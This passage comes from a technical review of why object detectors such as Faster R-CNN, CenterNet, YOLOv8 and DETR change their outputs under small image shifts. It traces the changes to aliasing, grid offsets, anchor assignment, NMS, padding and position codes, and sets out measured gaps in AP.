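
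Azulay and Weiss demonstrate this with a single bright point in two neighbouring positions:

| Step | Point at position 4 | Point at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| After keeping every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| After setting values below 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |

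The blur works as intended at first, since both sampled rows add up to 8, but the activation function then removes the point in one position and keeps it in the other. Whether this happens depends on the network's learned thresholds, so blurring alone cannot guarantee equivariance.

Activation functions may disrupt translation equivariance about as much as pooling does, as an experiment by Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026) suggests. In *UNet-AF*, they built an image-restoration network in which every component suppresses aliasing, then replaced one component at a time with its standard version. They measured equivariance in decibels, with higher values for smaller errors. The full network reached 81.6 decibels. Standard max-pooling reduced this to 46.3 and a standard activation function reduced it to 47.0, so the squared error grew roughly 3,000 times in each case. However, the network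 removes blur from images and does not detect objects. The test also included shifts by fractions of a pixel, for which activation functions cause errors even at full resolution, so it may overstate how much activation functions contribute to the error for whole-pixel shifts.

### From a grid cell to a box

The detector's head has to turn these coarse maps into boxes that are accurate to the pixel. In one dimension, a cell with index i on a grid with stride s predicts the centre of a box as

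x = s·i + d

where s·i is the position of the cell in the image and d is an offset that the network computes. (Some detectors place the reference point in the middle of the cell, which adds a constant.) *Faster R-CNN* scales the offset by the width of the anchor. If the anchor has its centre at x_a and a width of w_a, the network outputs a number t_x, and the centre of the box is x_a + w_a·t_x. The width of the box is w_a·exp(t_w), where t_w is another output.

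The centre of the car is at 440, which happens to be the position of cell 55 on a grid with a stride of 8. If the nearest cell is responsible for the car, a shift to the right has these effects:

| Shift in pixels | Centre of the car | Responsible cell and its position | Offset needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 55, at 440 | 0 |
| 1 | 441 | 55, at 440 | +1 |
| 3 | 443 | 55, at 440 | +3 |
| 5 | 445 | 56, at 448 | −3 |
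| 7 | 447 | 56, at 448 | −1 |
| 8 | 448 | 56, at 448 | 0 |

On a coarse grid, the responsible cell does not move with the car, so the offset must account for the shift. Once the car passes the midpoint between two cells, the neighbouring cell becomes responsible and needs an offset of the opposite sign.

Convolution guarantees only that the rows for shifts of 0 and 8 match. For shifts in between, the network has to learn from examples how the offset depends on the sampling phase. If it always predicted an offset of 0, the box would stay in place while the object moved several pixels, then jump by 8 pixels. The error would reach 4 pixels on this grid and 16 pixels on a grid with a stride of 32.

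Trained detectors do much better than that, but the task requires precision. The square anchors in *Faster R-CNN* are 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes t_x by 0.008, 0.004 or 0.002. The network has to produce that change from features that aliasing may have altered by far more.

Coarser grids also make the task harder by increasing the distance the offset has to cover. *Shallow Networks for High-Accuracy Road Object-Detection* (2016) points out that the resolution of the feature map determines how far an object can be from its nearest anchor, and that the network cannot learn the correction if the anchor is too far away.

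In a 2022 experiment for *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger tested how a text detector handles phases missing from its training images. They trained it on images of a white "×" on a black background, with the symbol only at every fourth pixel position, and the network learned to mark the symbol's centre with a peak of height 1. The choice of training positions would not matter for an equivariant network, but when they moved the symbol one pixel at a time, the height of the peak varied between 0.4 and 1.0.

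The swing repeated every four pixels, the spacing of the training positions, although the backbone has a total stride of 32. The network had therefore learned to respond at the phases it encountered in training and responded less reliably between them. This is a failure of downsampling as well as a gap in the data, since most of the swing disappeared when the researchers smoothed the feature maps before each downsampling step.

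They also trained the detector on photographs of real text, this time including random shifts among the training variations. They then moved test images by up to 16 pixels to either side and scored the results with the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Despite this training, the scores still depended on position, with a gap between best and worst of 12.9 percentage points on one public test set and 21.7 on another, which contains more and smaller text.

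### Which anchor learns the object

Training a detector to predict boxes first requires matching anchors to objects. The training procedure labels some anchors as positive, which should predict an object, and others as negative, which should predict background. Many detectors use IoU to assign these labels. SSD, an early single-pass detector, labels an anchor as positive if its IoU with the labelled box exceeds 0.5.

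Suppose an object and an anchor both measure 64 by 64 pixels. If they are offset horizontally by 21 pixels, their IoU is 43/85, or 0.506, and the anchor is positive. If the object moves one pixel further away, the IoU falls to 42/86, or 0.488, and the anchor's training label switches from positive to negative, even though the image has barely changed. Another anchor on the other side of the object may become positive at the same time.

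Some detectors soften this by leaving a gap between the IoU thresholds for the two labels. RetinaNet treats anchors with an IoU of at least 0.5 as positive and those below 0.4 as negative, and *Faster R-CNN* uses 0.7 and 0.3 for its proposals. Training ignores the anchors in between, so a one-pixel move can still change an anchor's label abruptly, but from "positive" to "ignored" rather than straight to "negative".

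Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, studied how this affects the detection of moving objects. They ran three detectors, two versions of SSD and one of the related model M2Det, on 73 videos and looked for frames in which an object's score suddenly dropped and then recovered. Among 8,140 cases of an object in a frame, they found between 264 and 367 such drops per detector. Most had an obvious cause, such as motion blur or another object in the way.

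For the rest, Hosoya and colleagues simulated motion by shifting or resizing the frame in small steps and recorded the scores of neighbouring anchors. In one example, the anchor in column 11 had the higher score when the image moved left, and the anchor in column 12 had the higher score when it moved right. Near the point where the higher score switched from one anchor to the other, the object was halfway between them and both scores were low, so the detector missed it. They attributed between 61 and 75 drops per detector to such switches, some of them between anchors of different sizes.

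To test whether the assignment rule was responsible, they replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Each anchor now received a weight between 0 and 1 that rose smoothly as its IoU increased from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the old rule, an anchor with an IoU of 0.501 was positive and one with 0.499 was not. Under the new rule, their weights are about 0.52 and 0.48. After retraining, they counted:

| Detector | Drops at handovers, sharp threshold | Drops at handovers, gradual weights | Change in AP50 |
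|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with VGG backbone | 73 | 11 | +0.7 |
| SSD with ResNet backbone | 61 | 14 | −0.1 |
| M2Det | 75 | 19 | +1.1 |

This is good evidence that the rule caused most of these drops, since the grids and strides stayed the same. The researchers assigned causes by looking at the frames and score curves, so the exact counts depend on their judgement. Drops they had attributed to blur and other external causes also became up to 31% less frequent, and they could not explain why.

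Later assignment rules adapt to each object. *Dynamic Label Assignment for Object Detection* (2022) describes a common one, ATSS. ATSS selects the anchors whose centres are closest to the centre of the labelled box, then sets the IoU threshold for that object to the mean of those anchors' IoU values plus one standard deviation. The threshold is no longer fixed, but assignment still depends on sampling phase, because the set of closest anchors and their IoU values change when the object moves relative to the grid.

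### Rounding in region pooling

In two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a small shift can also cause a jump when the second stage crops a region proposed by the first stage out of the feature map. The original cropping method, RoIPool, divides the region's coordinates by the stride and rounds them to whole cells. It then divides the rounded region into a fixed number of bins, typically 7 by 7, and rounds again.

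With a stride of 16, the left and right edges of the car, at 400 and 480, fall exactly on cells 25 and 30. After a shift of seven pixels, the edges are at 407 and 487, or 25.4 and 30.4 in units of cells. These round to 25 and 30 again, so the second stage receives features from the car's old position. After a shift of nine pixels, the edges round to 26 and 31, and the region jumps by 16 pixels.

The two edges need not change cells at the same time. If the car were 84 pixels wide, its right edge would be at 484, which still rounds to cell 30. A shift of five pixels would leave the left edge at cell 25 but move the right edge to cell 31. The region would grow from five cells to six, although the car's width had not changed.

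*Mask R-CNN* (2017) introduced a replacement, RoIAlign, which avoids rounding by interpolating between neighbouring cells to compute features at exact positions. This raised box AP by 5.8 points on a backbone with a stride of 32, but by only 0.5 points on a backbone that also provides finer maps, which is consistent with rounding doing more damage at larger strides. Both figures measure accuracy on unshifted images, so they do not show how much equivariance improved.

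Mask R-CNN suggested that rounding region coordinates might not affect classification, because classification "is robust to small translations". Azulay and Weiss later found that a one-pixel shift could change a classifier's answer up to 30% of the time. RoIAlign removes the rounding error in where the detector reads its features, but the features themselves still depend on how the image lines up with the downsampling grid.

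### How NMS turns small differences into large ones

NMS preserves equivariance only if its input is equivariant, and in practice the candidate boxes' scores vary with the sampling phase. A tiny change in score can then make NMS keep a visibly different box.

Suppose two cells propose these boxes for the car:

| Candidate | Box before the shift | Score before | Box after a one-pixel shift | Score after |
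|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (400, 300, 480, 420) | 0.81 | (401, 300, 481, 420) | 0.80 |
| B | (404, 298, 492, 422) | 0.80 | (405, 298, 493, 422) | 0.81 |

Both boxes move by exactly one pixel, as they should, and each score changes by 0.01. The IoU between them is 0.80, so NMS keeps only one. It keeps A before the shift and B after it. In the detector's output, the right edge of the car moves from 480 to 493, which is 12 pixels too far.

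The overlap threshold in NMS creates another sharp boundary. Two pedestrians standing side by side might have boxes of equal height, each 40 pixels wide. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps both boxes if their centers are 14 pixels apart, because their IoU is 26/54, or 0.48. If an error in one predicted offset brings the centers one pixel closer, the IoU rises to 27/53, or 0.51, and NMS deletes the box with the lower score.

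CenterNet replaces NMS with a search for local peaks, but this does not avoid the problem. An object midway between two cells can produce nearly equal values in both, and a tiny change then decides which cell supplies the box. Manfredi and Wang suspect that this simpler selection may be worse at keeping the best box. CenterNet was the most sensitive to one-pixel shifts of the three detectors they tested.

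### Detectors without anchors and detectors with transformers

CenterNet is one of several detectors that do not use anchor boxes. Some of these predict the corners of each box as points, while others predict a box directly from every cell. They do not need to match objects with anchors of predefined shapes, but their cells still lie on a coarse grid. CenterNet's output grid has a stride of 4, and the detector still has to decide which cells should respond to an object. Both detectors with anchors and those that work from object centres depend on the sampling phase. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* (2019), the essential difference between single-pass detectors of these two kinds is how they define positive and negative training samples.

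Some newer detectors, such as RT-DETR, use transformers, networks in which every position can exchange information with every other. RT-DETR has no NMS step, but its transformer layers work on feature maps from a backbone that downsamples in the usual way, so its outputs should also depend on the sampling phase.

A user of the forum run by Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLOv8 detector, tested this in 2026 and posted the results as *Periodic confidence oscillations under 1px circular vertical shifts in YOLOv8 and RT-DETR*. Each test image contained one defect covering about 1% to 4% of the image. The user moved the image down one pixel at a time, wrapping the bottom rows around to the top, and recorded the defect's confidence score at every step. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR both found the defect almost every time, but its score rose and fell in a pattern that repeated every 32 pixels, with correlations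 of about 0.95 to 0.99 between one repetition and the next.

The user then varied the size of the image file. Both programs resize images to 640 pixels before detection, so the period in the file should change with the scaling factor if the cause lies in the network:

| Image file | Resizing | Period in the file | Period at the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 × 320 | Doubled | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |
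| 640 × 640 | None | 32 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 1280 × 1280 | Halved | 64 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 1700 × 1200, YOLOv8 | Shrunk with its proportions kept | 85 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 1700 × 1200, RT-DETR | Squeezed into a square | 60 pixels | 32 pixels |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. The same image gave two different periods because the two programs resize it differently, but both periods correspond to 32 pixels at the network's input. This rules out a pattern in the image as the cause.

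To find out which part of the network caused the oscillation, the user tested two modified versions of YOLOv8, which normally predicts boxes on grids with strides of 8, 16 and 32. The first made no predictions on the stride-32 grid but still computed the stride-32 feature map and merged it into the finer ones, and the oscillation's period stayed at 32 pixels. The second did not compute the stride-32 map at all, and the period fell to 16 pixels. The period therefore matches the stride of the coarsest map the network computes, even if no boxes are predicted directly from it.

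Downsampling in the backbone may also explain why Manfredi and Wang still gained little when they gave CenterNet an output grid as fine as the image. The forum user saw the same periodic pattern in YOLO26, which works without NMS, so NMS cannot be the source of the oscillation.

In a further test, the user changed the stride of YOLOv8's first layer from 2 to 1, which halves all later strides and should therefore halve the period to 16 pixels. The user first reported that the pattern had hardly changed, but after repeating the test on 640 by 640 pixel images, reported that 16 pixels had become the dominant period. The user does not explain the difference in the post.

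The experiment is first-hand, but nobody has reviewed it. It used images of defects rather than road scenes or everyday photographs, and the user doesn't say how many. The user also describes strong repetitions at 64, 96 and 128 pixels as a separate finding, but any pattern that repeats every 32 pixels also repeats at those distances. Most importantly, the user rescaled the scores to a common range before comparing them, so the correlations measure how regular the oscillation is, not how large. A score that swings between 0.90 and 0.91 could produce the same correlations as one that swings between 0.4 and 0.9.

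## How padding makes detection depend on position

A publicly available traffic-light detector found a small but clearly visible light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next. The car had moved forward between the frames, so the main difference was a small vertical shift. Sampling phase can cause such failures, but Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (*Mind the Pad*, 2021) traced this one to padding, the artificial values that a network adds around an image or feature map so that its filters can work at the edge.

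### From a border trace to a blind spot

A 3×3 filter centred on the outermost cell of a feature map needs values from outside the map, and most networks supply a ring of zeros. Without the ring, each convolution would shrink the map by two cells in height and width, and a corner pixel would enter only one of the filter's calculations instead of four. A pixel further in enters nine.

The zeros leave a trace because the values next to them are usually not zero. Take a blank image. The first layer adds a learned constant to every result, so its output is the same number everywhere, say 1. Suppose each later layer adds up three neighbouring cells in a row, with a zero beyond the left edge. The left end of the row then develops like this:

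| Layer | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fourth | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 27 |

Even when the image is blank, padding makes feature-map cells near the border differ from the rest, and the affected strip grows by one cell per layer. Downsampling widens the strip further when measured in input pixels.

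Alsallakh and colleagues ran the same test on the traffic-light detector, a version of SSD. They fed it an image of zeros and averaged the feature maps of each layer. The average was constant in the first layer and had a frame one cell wide in the second. The frame thickened in later layers, and from about the eighth layer lines spread into the interior. The same lines appeared when they averaged the maps over real road scenes.

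The detector looks for small objects on a grid of 45 by 80 anchors, using 512 feature maps. At each anchor, it computes a score for "background" and for each type of traffic light. The lines raised the background score and lowered the traffic-light scores in a band of anchors near the top of the image. In one road scene, a clearly visible light inside this band scored 7%, far too low for the detector to report it. When the researchers shifted the scene up or down to move the light out of the band, its score was high again.

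They then made test images with a single light, varied its position, and recorded its score at each one. The scores collapsed exactly along the band.

Symmetric padding removed the band. It repeats the outermost values instead of inserting zeros, so a row that starts a, b, c becomes a, a, b, c. With this padding, each layer in the table above would be constant, at 1, 3, 9 and 27. The scores became nearly the same everywhere except for a periodic variation, which the paper attributes to the anchors. The two causes of position dependence can be told apart because the effect of the padding depends on the distance to the border, while the effect of the grid repeats at regular intervals.

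After the detector was retrained with symmetric padding, its AP50 rose from 49.6% to 57% and its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.75 from 3.7% to 8.4%. These results cover one detector on one dataset, and the map of scores by position is more direct evidence about equivariance.

### Padding on one side only

Downsampling layers can use the padding on one side of a map and skip it on the other. For example, a filter might be three cells wide and move two cells at a time, with one zero added at each end of the row. A row of 224 cells then becomes 226 cells. The filter starts at cells 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its last position covers cells 223 to 225, so it never reaches the zero on the right, at cell 226. A row of 225 cells becomes 227 cells, the last position covers cells 225 to 227, and the filter uses both zeros.

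In general, a filter of size k with a stride of s that produces n_out values covers s·(n_out − 1) + k cells. The padded row has n_in + 2p cells, where p is the padding at each end. The layer uses the padding evenly if the two numbers match:

n_in = s·(n_out − 1) + k − 2p

This condition must hold at every downsampling layer, for both width and height. Alsallakh and colleagues apply it to ResNet and MobileNet, two families of classification networks that often serve as backbones. Both have five downsampling layers with s = 2 and k − 2p = 1, so the condition becomes n_in − 1 = 2·(n_out − 1). Over five layers the factors of 2 multiply to 32, so the input width and height must each have the form 32a + 1, where a is an integer.

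| Input size | Size after each downsampling layer | Layers with uneven padding |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 112, 56, 28, 14, 7 | All five |
| 225 | 113, 57, 29, 15, 8 | None |

Image classifiers are usually trained at 224 pixels, and detectors commonly use 640. Both sizes are multiples of 32, so they fail the condition in any network with downsampling layers of this kind. The right size depends on the design, though. VGG shrinks its maps with 2×2 windows and no padding, so it needs a multiple of 32, such as 224.

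In ResNet and MobileNet, uneven padding exposes the filters to zeros at the top and left far more often than at the bottom and right. The average filters near the downsampling layers came out visibly lopsided, which also matters for mirrored images. To remove the imbalance, the researchers added one row and one column of constant values to each training image, on randomly chosen sides, and retrained the networks. The filters became much more symmetric and the classifiers slightly more accurate:

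| Network | Accuracy at 224 | Accuracy at 225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

As a control, they retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at 226 pixels and saw no further improvement, which they take as evidence that even padding, not the larger input, produced the gain. This control doesn't separate the two explanations well, because at 226 pixels only the first layer pads unevenly, and the final map is 8×8 cells instead of 7×7, just as it is at 225 pixels. Padding the images to 256 pixels would be a better test, because the final map would still be 8×8 but all five layers would pad unevenly.

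Another of their results supports their explanation better. With circular (wrap-around) padding, ResNet-18 reached 70.28% at 224 pixels. This gain was as large as the one from changing the input to 225 pixels, even though the final map was still 7×7.

### How networks learn absolute position

The band in the traffic-light detector was useless for its task, but training can also turn border effects into a source of information about position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) demonstrated this with a very small network. It had one convolution layer with a single 5×5 filter and zero padding, and it passed on only the largest value in the resulting map. The network had to determine whether a picture patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image, and it classified every image correctly. With an equivariant layer, it could only have guessed, because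 the maximum of a map does not record where it occurred.

A simple filter can make a padded layer's output depend on position. If the filter's only non-zero weight is in one corner, the layer shifts the image two pixels up and two pixels to the left. A bright pixel in the top-left corner then falls outside the map and disappears, while one in the bottom-right corner remains. The map's largest value is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

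With a single small filter, this works only near the image's edge. In a deep network, each cell of a late feature map depends on a large area of the input, called its receptive field, so the edge can affect any cell whose receptive field reaches it. To measure how far this effect extends, Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in one of two opposite corners of a black square and surrounded the square with a black border of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the corners with a border of 128 pixels. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, could not distinguish them far from the image's edge.

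In a 224×224 image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so position information can reach every pixel. Road images are larger, and the centre of a 1280×720 image is 360 pixels from the nearest edge. The ResNet-18 result does not show that the effect extends that far.

Networks also learn position without being trained to. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze the weights of networks trained to classify photographs, then trained one small, unpadded extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their feature maps. The correlation between predicted and true position was 0.01 when the layer received only the image, 0.74 with features from VGG and 0.93 with those from ResNet-152. Even on black images, which offer no visual clues, it was 0.75 with VGG and 0.99 with ResNet-152.

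The correlation rose from 0.10 with VGG's first group of layers to 0.66 with its last, which fits the effect of padding spreading inward layer by layer. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG, the correlation with all layers combined fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They didn't retrain the network, so part of the drop may come from running it without the padding it was trained with.

A network can carry position information without relying on it. Kayhan and van Gemert tested for reliance with images of a red and a green block on a black background. The task was to say which block was on the left. In training, the images with red on the left had both blocks near the top, and the others had them near the bottom. The researchers then tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on images with the heights swapped:

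| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full zero padding adds enough zeros for every weight of the filter to reach every pixel, so the filter uses all pixels equally. The network with this padding did not depend on height, while the one without any padding depended on it completely. In this experiment, the dependence therefore comes from the layer treating pixels near the border differently from others, rather than from the zeros themselves.

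The test is deliberately extreme, because height predicted the answer perfectly in training. Correlations in ordinary photographs are weaker, so a network gains less by relying on them.

### Position codes in transformers

In transformer detectors, the dependence on position is part of the design. Without further information, a transformer would treat the cells of a feature map as an unordered set. Designers therefore add a code p_i for the row and column of each cell i to its features x_i. The strength of the connection between cells i and j then depends on

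(x_i + p_i)ᵀ A (x_j + p_j)

where A is a matrix that the network learns. If an object moves by a whole number of cells, its features move along but the codes stay in place, so the products generally change. This breaks the guarantee of equivariance even for shifts by a multiple of the stride, which a convolutional network would handle correctly away from its borders. Training can teach the network to compensate, but nothing in the formula forces it to.

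DETR, the detector that introduced this approach, cannot simply drop the position codes. It predicts a box directly as fractions of the image's width and height, without an anchor to supply the location, so it needs some source of absolute position.

### Grey bars around the image

Many detection programs add another kind of padding before the network receives the image. To fit a 1280×720 image into a 640×640 square, the program shrinks it to 640×360 and fills the remaining 280 rows with grey bars, split equally above and below. This is called letterboxing, and it keeps objects in proportion. In *Obstacle Detection for BVLOS Drones* (2021), a detector's AP averaged over classes was 88.1% with letterboxing and 79.1% with images stretched to fit, although the stretched results varied considerably between training runs.

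Black padding bars create a strong artificial edge. *YOLOPoint Joint Keypoint and Object Detection* (2024) reports that they led a network to mark false keypoints (distinctive points such as corners) beside them. To avoid this, the developers filled the whole canvas with four photographs side by side during the first stage of training.

A plain border can also improve detection. *YOLOv6* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that the test software for several YOLO detectors puts a grey border 16 pixels wide around every image, in addition to any bars. The border contains no information, but removing it lowered the AP of three versions of YOLOv6 by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Li and colleagues say that the border helps with objects near the edge, and they suspect a link to training images that combine four photographs with grey areas around them. Leaving such images out of the last phase of training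 reduced the drop in AP for two of the three versions, to 0.2 and 0.5 points, so these images explain at most part of the effect.

Letterboxing can also distort an equivariance test. If a tester cuts 20 rows off the top of the 1280×720 image, every object should move up by 10 pixels at the network's input. But the shorter image gets thicker bars, 145 rows instead of 140, which move the picture back down by 5 pixels, so the objects move up by only 5. Keeping the crop at a constant size avoids this.

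### Lower accuracy near the border

Detectors do find fewer objects correctly near the edges of photographs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, divided images into five nested zones and computed AP separately for each. On COCO, all the detectors they compared did worse in the outermost zone than at the centre:

| Detector | AP in the outermost zone | AP in the central zone |
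|---|---|---|
| DETR | 29.8 | 45.7 |
| GFocal, a single-pass detector | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 36.0 | 46.7 |

A further experiment suggests that neither padding nor, in DETR's case, the position codes explain why detection depends on position. Zheng and colleagues cut 14,976 objects out of test photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them in a 3×3 grid on a black background. GFocal did worst in the central cell. Objects that came from the middle of their original photographs were easier to detect in every cell. The paper concludes that objects near the edge of a photograph look subtly different from those in the middle, and that detectors get less training on objects near the edge.

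This is good evidence against using the drop in AP at the border as a measure of position dependence. It does not rule out blind spots like the one in the traffic-light detector, because the grid had only nine positions and all the objects were the same size. That blind spot was a narrow band that affected small objects. The next section describes another test of position bias, which uses aerial photographs.

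Recent work outside object detection still finds effects of padding. *AdaSpot* (2026), a system that finds the exact moment of events in sports videos, first selects a region of each frame to examine at high resolution. The selected regions drifted towards the middle of the frame and accuracy fell with zero padding, but its developers saw no drift in any experiment when the padding repeated the border values. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) studies centre bias in CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text, by placing objects of fixed size in different cells of a grid.

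### Position as useful evidence

Cars rarely appear in the sky. A detector that takes this into account can be more accurate than one that ignores it, but using this information makes it violate the equivariance relation.

Suppose a blurred patch is 20 times as likely to appear where there is a car as where there is none. In the part of the image that shows the road, one in ten candidate boxes might contain a car. The odds of a car are then 20 to 9, and the right confidence score is 69%. In the part that usually shows sky, perhaps one candidate in 10,000 contains a car, and the right score for the same patch is 0.2%. A detector that gave both patches the same score would be equivariant but less accurate.

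Kayhan and van Gemert accept this argument. They write that a network should use absolute position if position really does distinguish between classes, and they object only to accidental correlations learned from too little data. Their measurements fit that view. With 50 training images per class, a ResNet-50 classifier reached 31.1% accuracy with full zero padding, which hides position, and 26.4% with the usual padding. With all the training data, the two kinds of padding did about equally well.

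Islam and colleagues suggest that position information helps more in tasks where location matters, since birds, for example, are often in the sky. When they trained VGG to classify every pixel, its mean IoU was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. But this comparison doesn't isolate the value of position, because a network without padding also makes much less use of the pixels near the border. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute such large drops in performance to this reduced use of border pixels.

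Even where position is informative, it justifies only some violations of equivariance. The share of candidates that contain a car hardly changes over seven pixels, so position cannot explain a score that drops sharply after a small shift. Position also does not justify a box that fails to move with the car. Traffic lights are not unusually rare in one narrow band of the image, so the 7% score was an error.

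A detector can also use much of this evidence without absolute position. Shifting the image moves the road and the horizon along with a car in the scene, so the car stays below the horizon but may no longer be in the lower half of the image. For a camera mounted on a vehicle, these two descriptions of position usually agree. They differ when the vehicle brakes and its nose dips, because the horizon and every object then rise in the image.

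## How much detections change when an image shifts by a few pixels

Downsampling, prediction grids and padding cause detectors to violate translation equivariance. In 2020, Manfredi and Wang made the first quantitative study of these violations in whole detectors. They shifted COCO's validation photographs by at most one pixel and found that this could change a detector's AP50 by five to eight points if someone picked the best or worst position separately for each photograph.

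### AP variation

Manfredi and Wang place each photograph on the black canvas in four positions: the original one, shifted one pixel to the side, shifted one pixel up or down, and shifted both ways. They run the detector on all four copies, then look for the set of copies, one per photograph, that gives the highest AP for the whole dataset and the set that gives the lowest. The AP variation is the difference between these two APs.

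An exact search is infeasible. Four copies of each of 5,000 photographs give 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The best copy of each photograph can't be chosen independently, because AP pools the predictions from all images and sorts them by score. A false alarm with a score of 0.8 lowers AP more if many correct detections elsewhere score 0.7 than if they score 0.9, and those scores depend on which copies are chosen for the other photographs.

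Manfredi and Wang therefore use a greedy search, which makes its choice for one photograph at a time instead of comparing whole combinations. The search may miss the true extremes, but the combinations it finds are real, so the true best AP is at least as high as the reported one, the true worst is at least as low, and the gap between them is at least as large.

### Results for shifts of one pixel

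| Detector | Design | Gap in AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Single pass, with anchor boxes | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stages, with anchor boxes | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | Single pass, without anchor boxes | 8.1 |

All three designs have the problem. The detectors differ in many ways, and three are too few to show which design choice is responsible for their order. CenterNet's ordinary AP50 in this study is 53.0, so its gap is about 15% of its score.

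Most of the gap must come from lost objects, changed classes and scores, or larger jumps in box position. Boxes that stay in place when the image moves cannot explain gaps this large, since shifting every box by one pixel reduced Mask R-CNN's AP50 by only 1.5% in Borji's experiment.

Manfredi and Wang also tested larger shifts, using RetinaNet and a sample of 100 images. The gap between the best and worst results rose from 6.2 points with a limit of one pixel to 21.5 with a limit of fifteen. The gap would widen even if every position were equally good on average, because a higher limit gives the search more positions to choose from. A limit of one pixel in each direction allows four positions per image, while a limit of fifteen allows 256, if the search may use all of them. The increase therefore doesn't show that a fifteen-pixel shift does more than three times as much harm as a one-pixel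 shift.

### Four attempts to find the cause

Manfredi and Wang then changed one thing at a time and measured the gap again.

They first added blur filters before the downsampling steps and report that this made the gaps about 30% smaller. Aliasing in the backbone therefore causes part of the gaps, but most of the difference remains with the filters in place. This fits Azulay and Weiss's argument that activation functions create new fine detail after the blur.

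For RetinaNet with blur filters, the table in the preprint gives a lowest AP50 of 51.4 and a highest of 58.6, which are 7.2 points apart, but it lists the gap as 3.4. The gap without the filters was 5.1, so a gap of 7.2 would mean that the filters made RetinaNet worse. A gap of 3.4 is a reduction of a third and agrees with the preprint's text, so the mistake is more likely in the lowest or highest AP50. Anyone who wants to use those two values should rerun the test.

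The second change gave CenterNet an output grid as fine as the image, but the gap only shrank from 8.1 to 7.6 points. It should have shrunk far more if grid spacing were the main problem, so this result suggests that the problem lies mainly in the backbone.

Third, they tested whether the gap comes from photographers' habit of putting the subject near the middle. They used aerial images, which aren't composed around a particular car or building, and CenterNet's gap was 5.8 points instead of 8.1.

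This is the weakest of the four results. Aerial images also differ from COCO in object types, sizes and backgrounds, and any of these could change the gap. Framing habits also seem unlikely to produce a one-pixel effect. A photographer who centres a dog does so to within perhaps a hundred pixels, which leaves the dog's position modulo 32 to chance. COCO should therefore contain objects at every sampling phase, as aerial images do. Framing habits could plausibly explain a different failure, in which detectors do badly with objects far from the centre.

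In the last test, merging CenterNet's predictions from all four copies raised AP50 from 53.0 to 55.2. Merging equivalent predictions would have gained nothing, so the four sets must have differed in some of their correct detections or some of their mistakes.

Merging makes a detector more accurate but not equivariant. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the four merged copies have horizontal offsets of one and two pixels instead of zero and one, so only two of the four copies are the same as before. For a network with a total stride of 32, exact equivariance would require all 32 × 32 = 1,024 offsets, and would still hold only away from the borders. Manfredi and Wang conclude that none of the remedies they tried provides full equivariance.

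A newer experiment shows that the same trick works with transformers, which cut the image into square patches before processing it. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, averaged a network's predictions over several positions of the patch grid. The task was to label every pixel of a street scene with a class, and the score was the mean IoU between predicted and true regions:

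| Grid positions averaged | Mean IoU | Running time relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.90 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 53.22 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 53.53 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 53.53 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 53.58 | 16.7 |

The four positions lie half a patch apart. Four random shifts within a patch reached only 53.00, so spreading the positions evenly seems to help. CenterNet still gained 2.2 points of AP50 from four copies that were all within one pixel of each other. The two gains can't be compared directly because the tasks and metrics differ.

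### What a gap of five points means

RetinaNet's gap of 5.1 points compares the best and worst positions chosen separately for each image, so it can be larger than the effect of shifting every image by one pixel. For example, suppose a detector is tested on 100 images with one object each, and it misses five objects at every position, but a different five each time. It finds 95% of the objects at any single position. With four positions, it misses 20 objects if we choose the worst position for each image and none if we choose the best, so the gap is 20 points even though no position is worse than any other. With 20 positions, the gap would be 100 points.

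AP variation is thus the range between two extremes that only someone who knows the labels could select. It is also not a violation rate, since any two positions in the example disagree about ten objects, half as many as the gap suggests. The worst case may still matter to a safety engineer, because a car's camera captures each scene in whatever position it happens to appear. But the worst position for one scene is rarely also the worst for the other 4,999.

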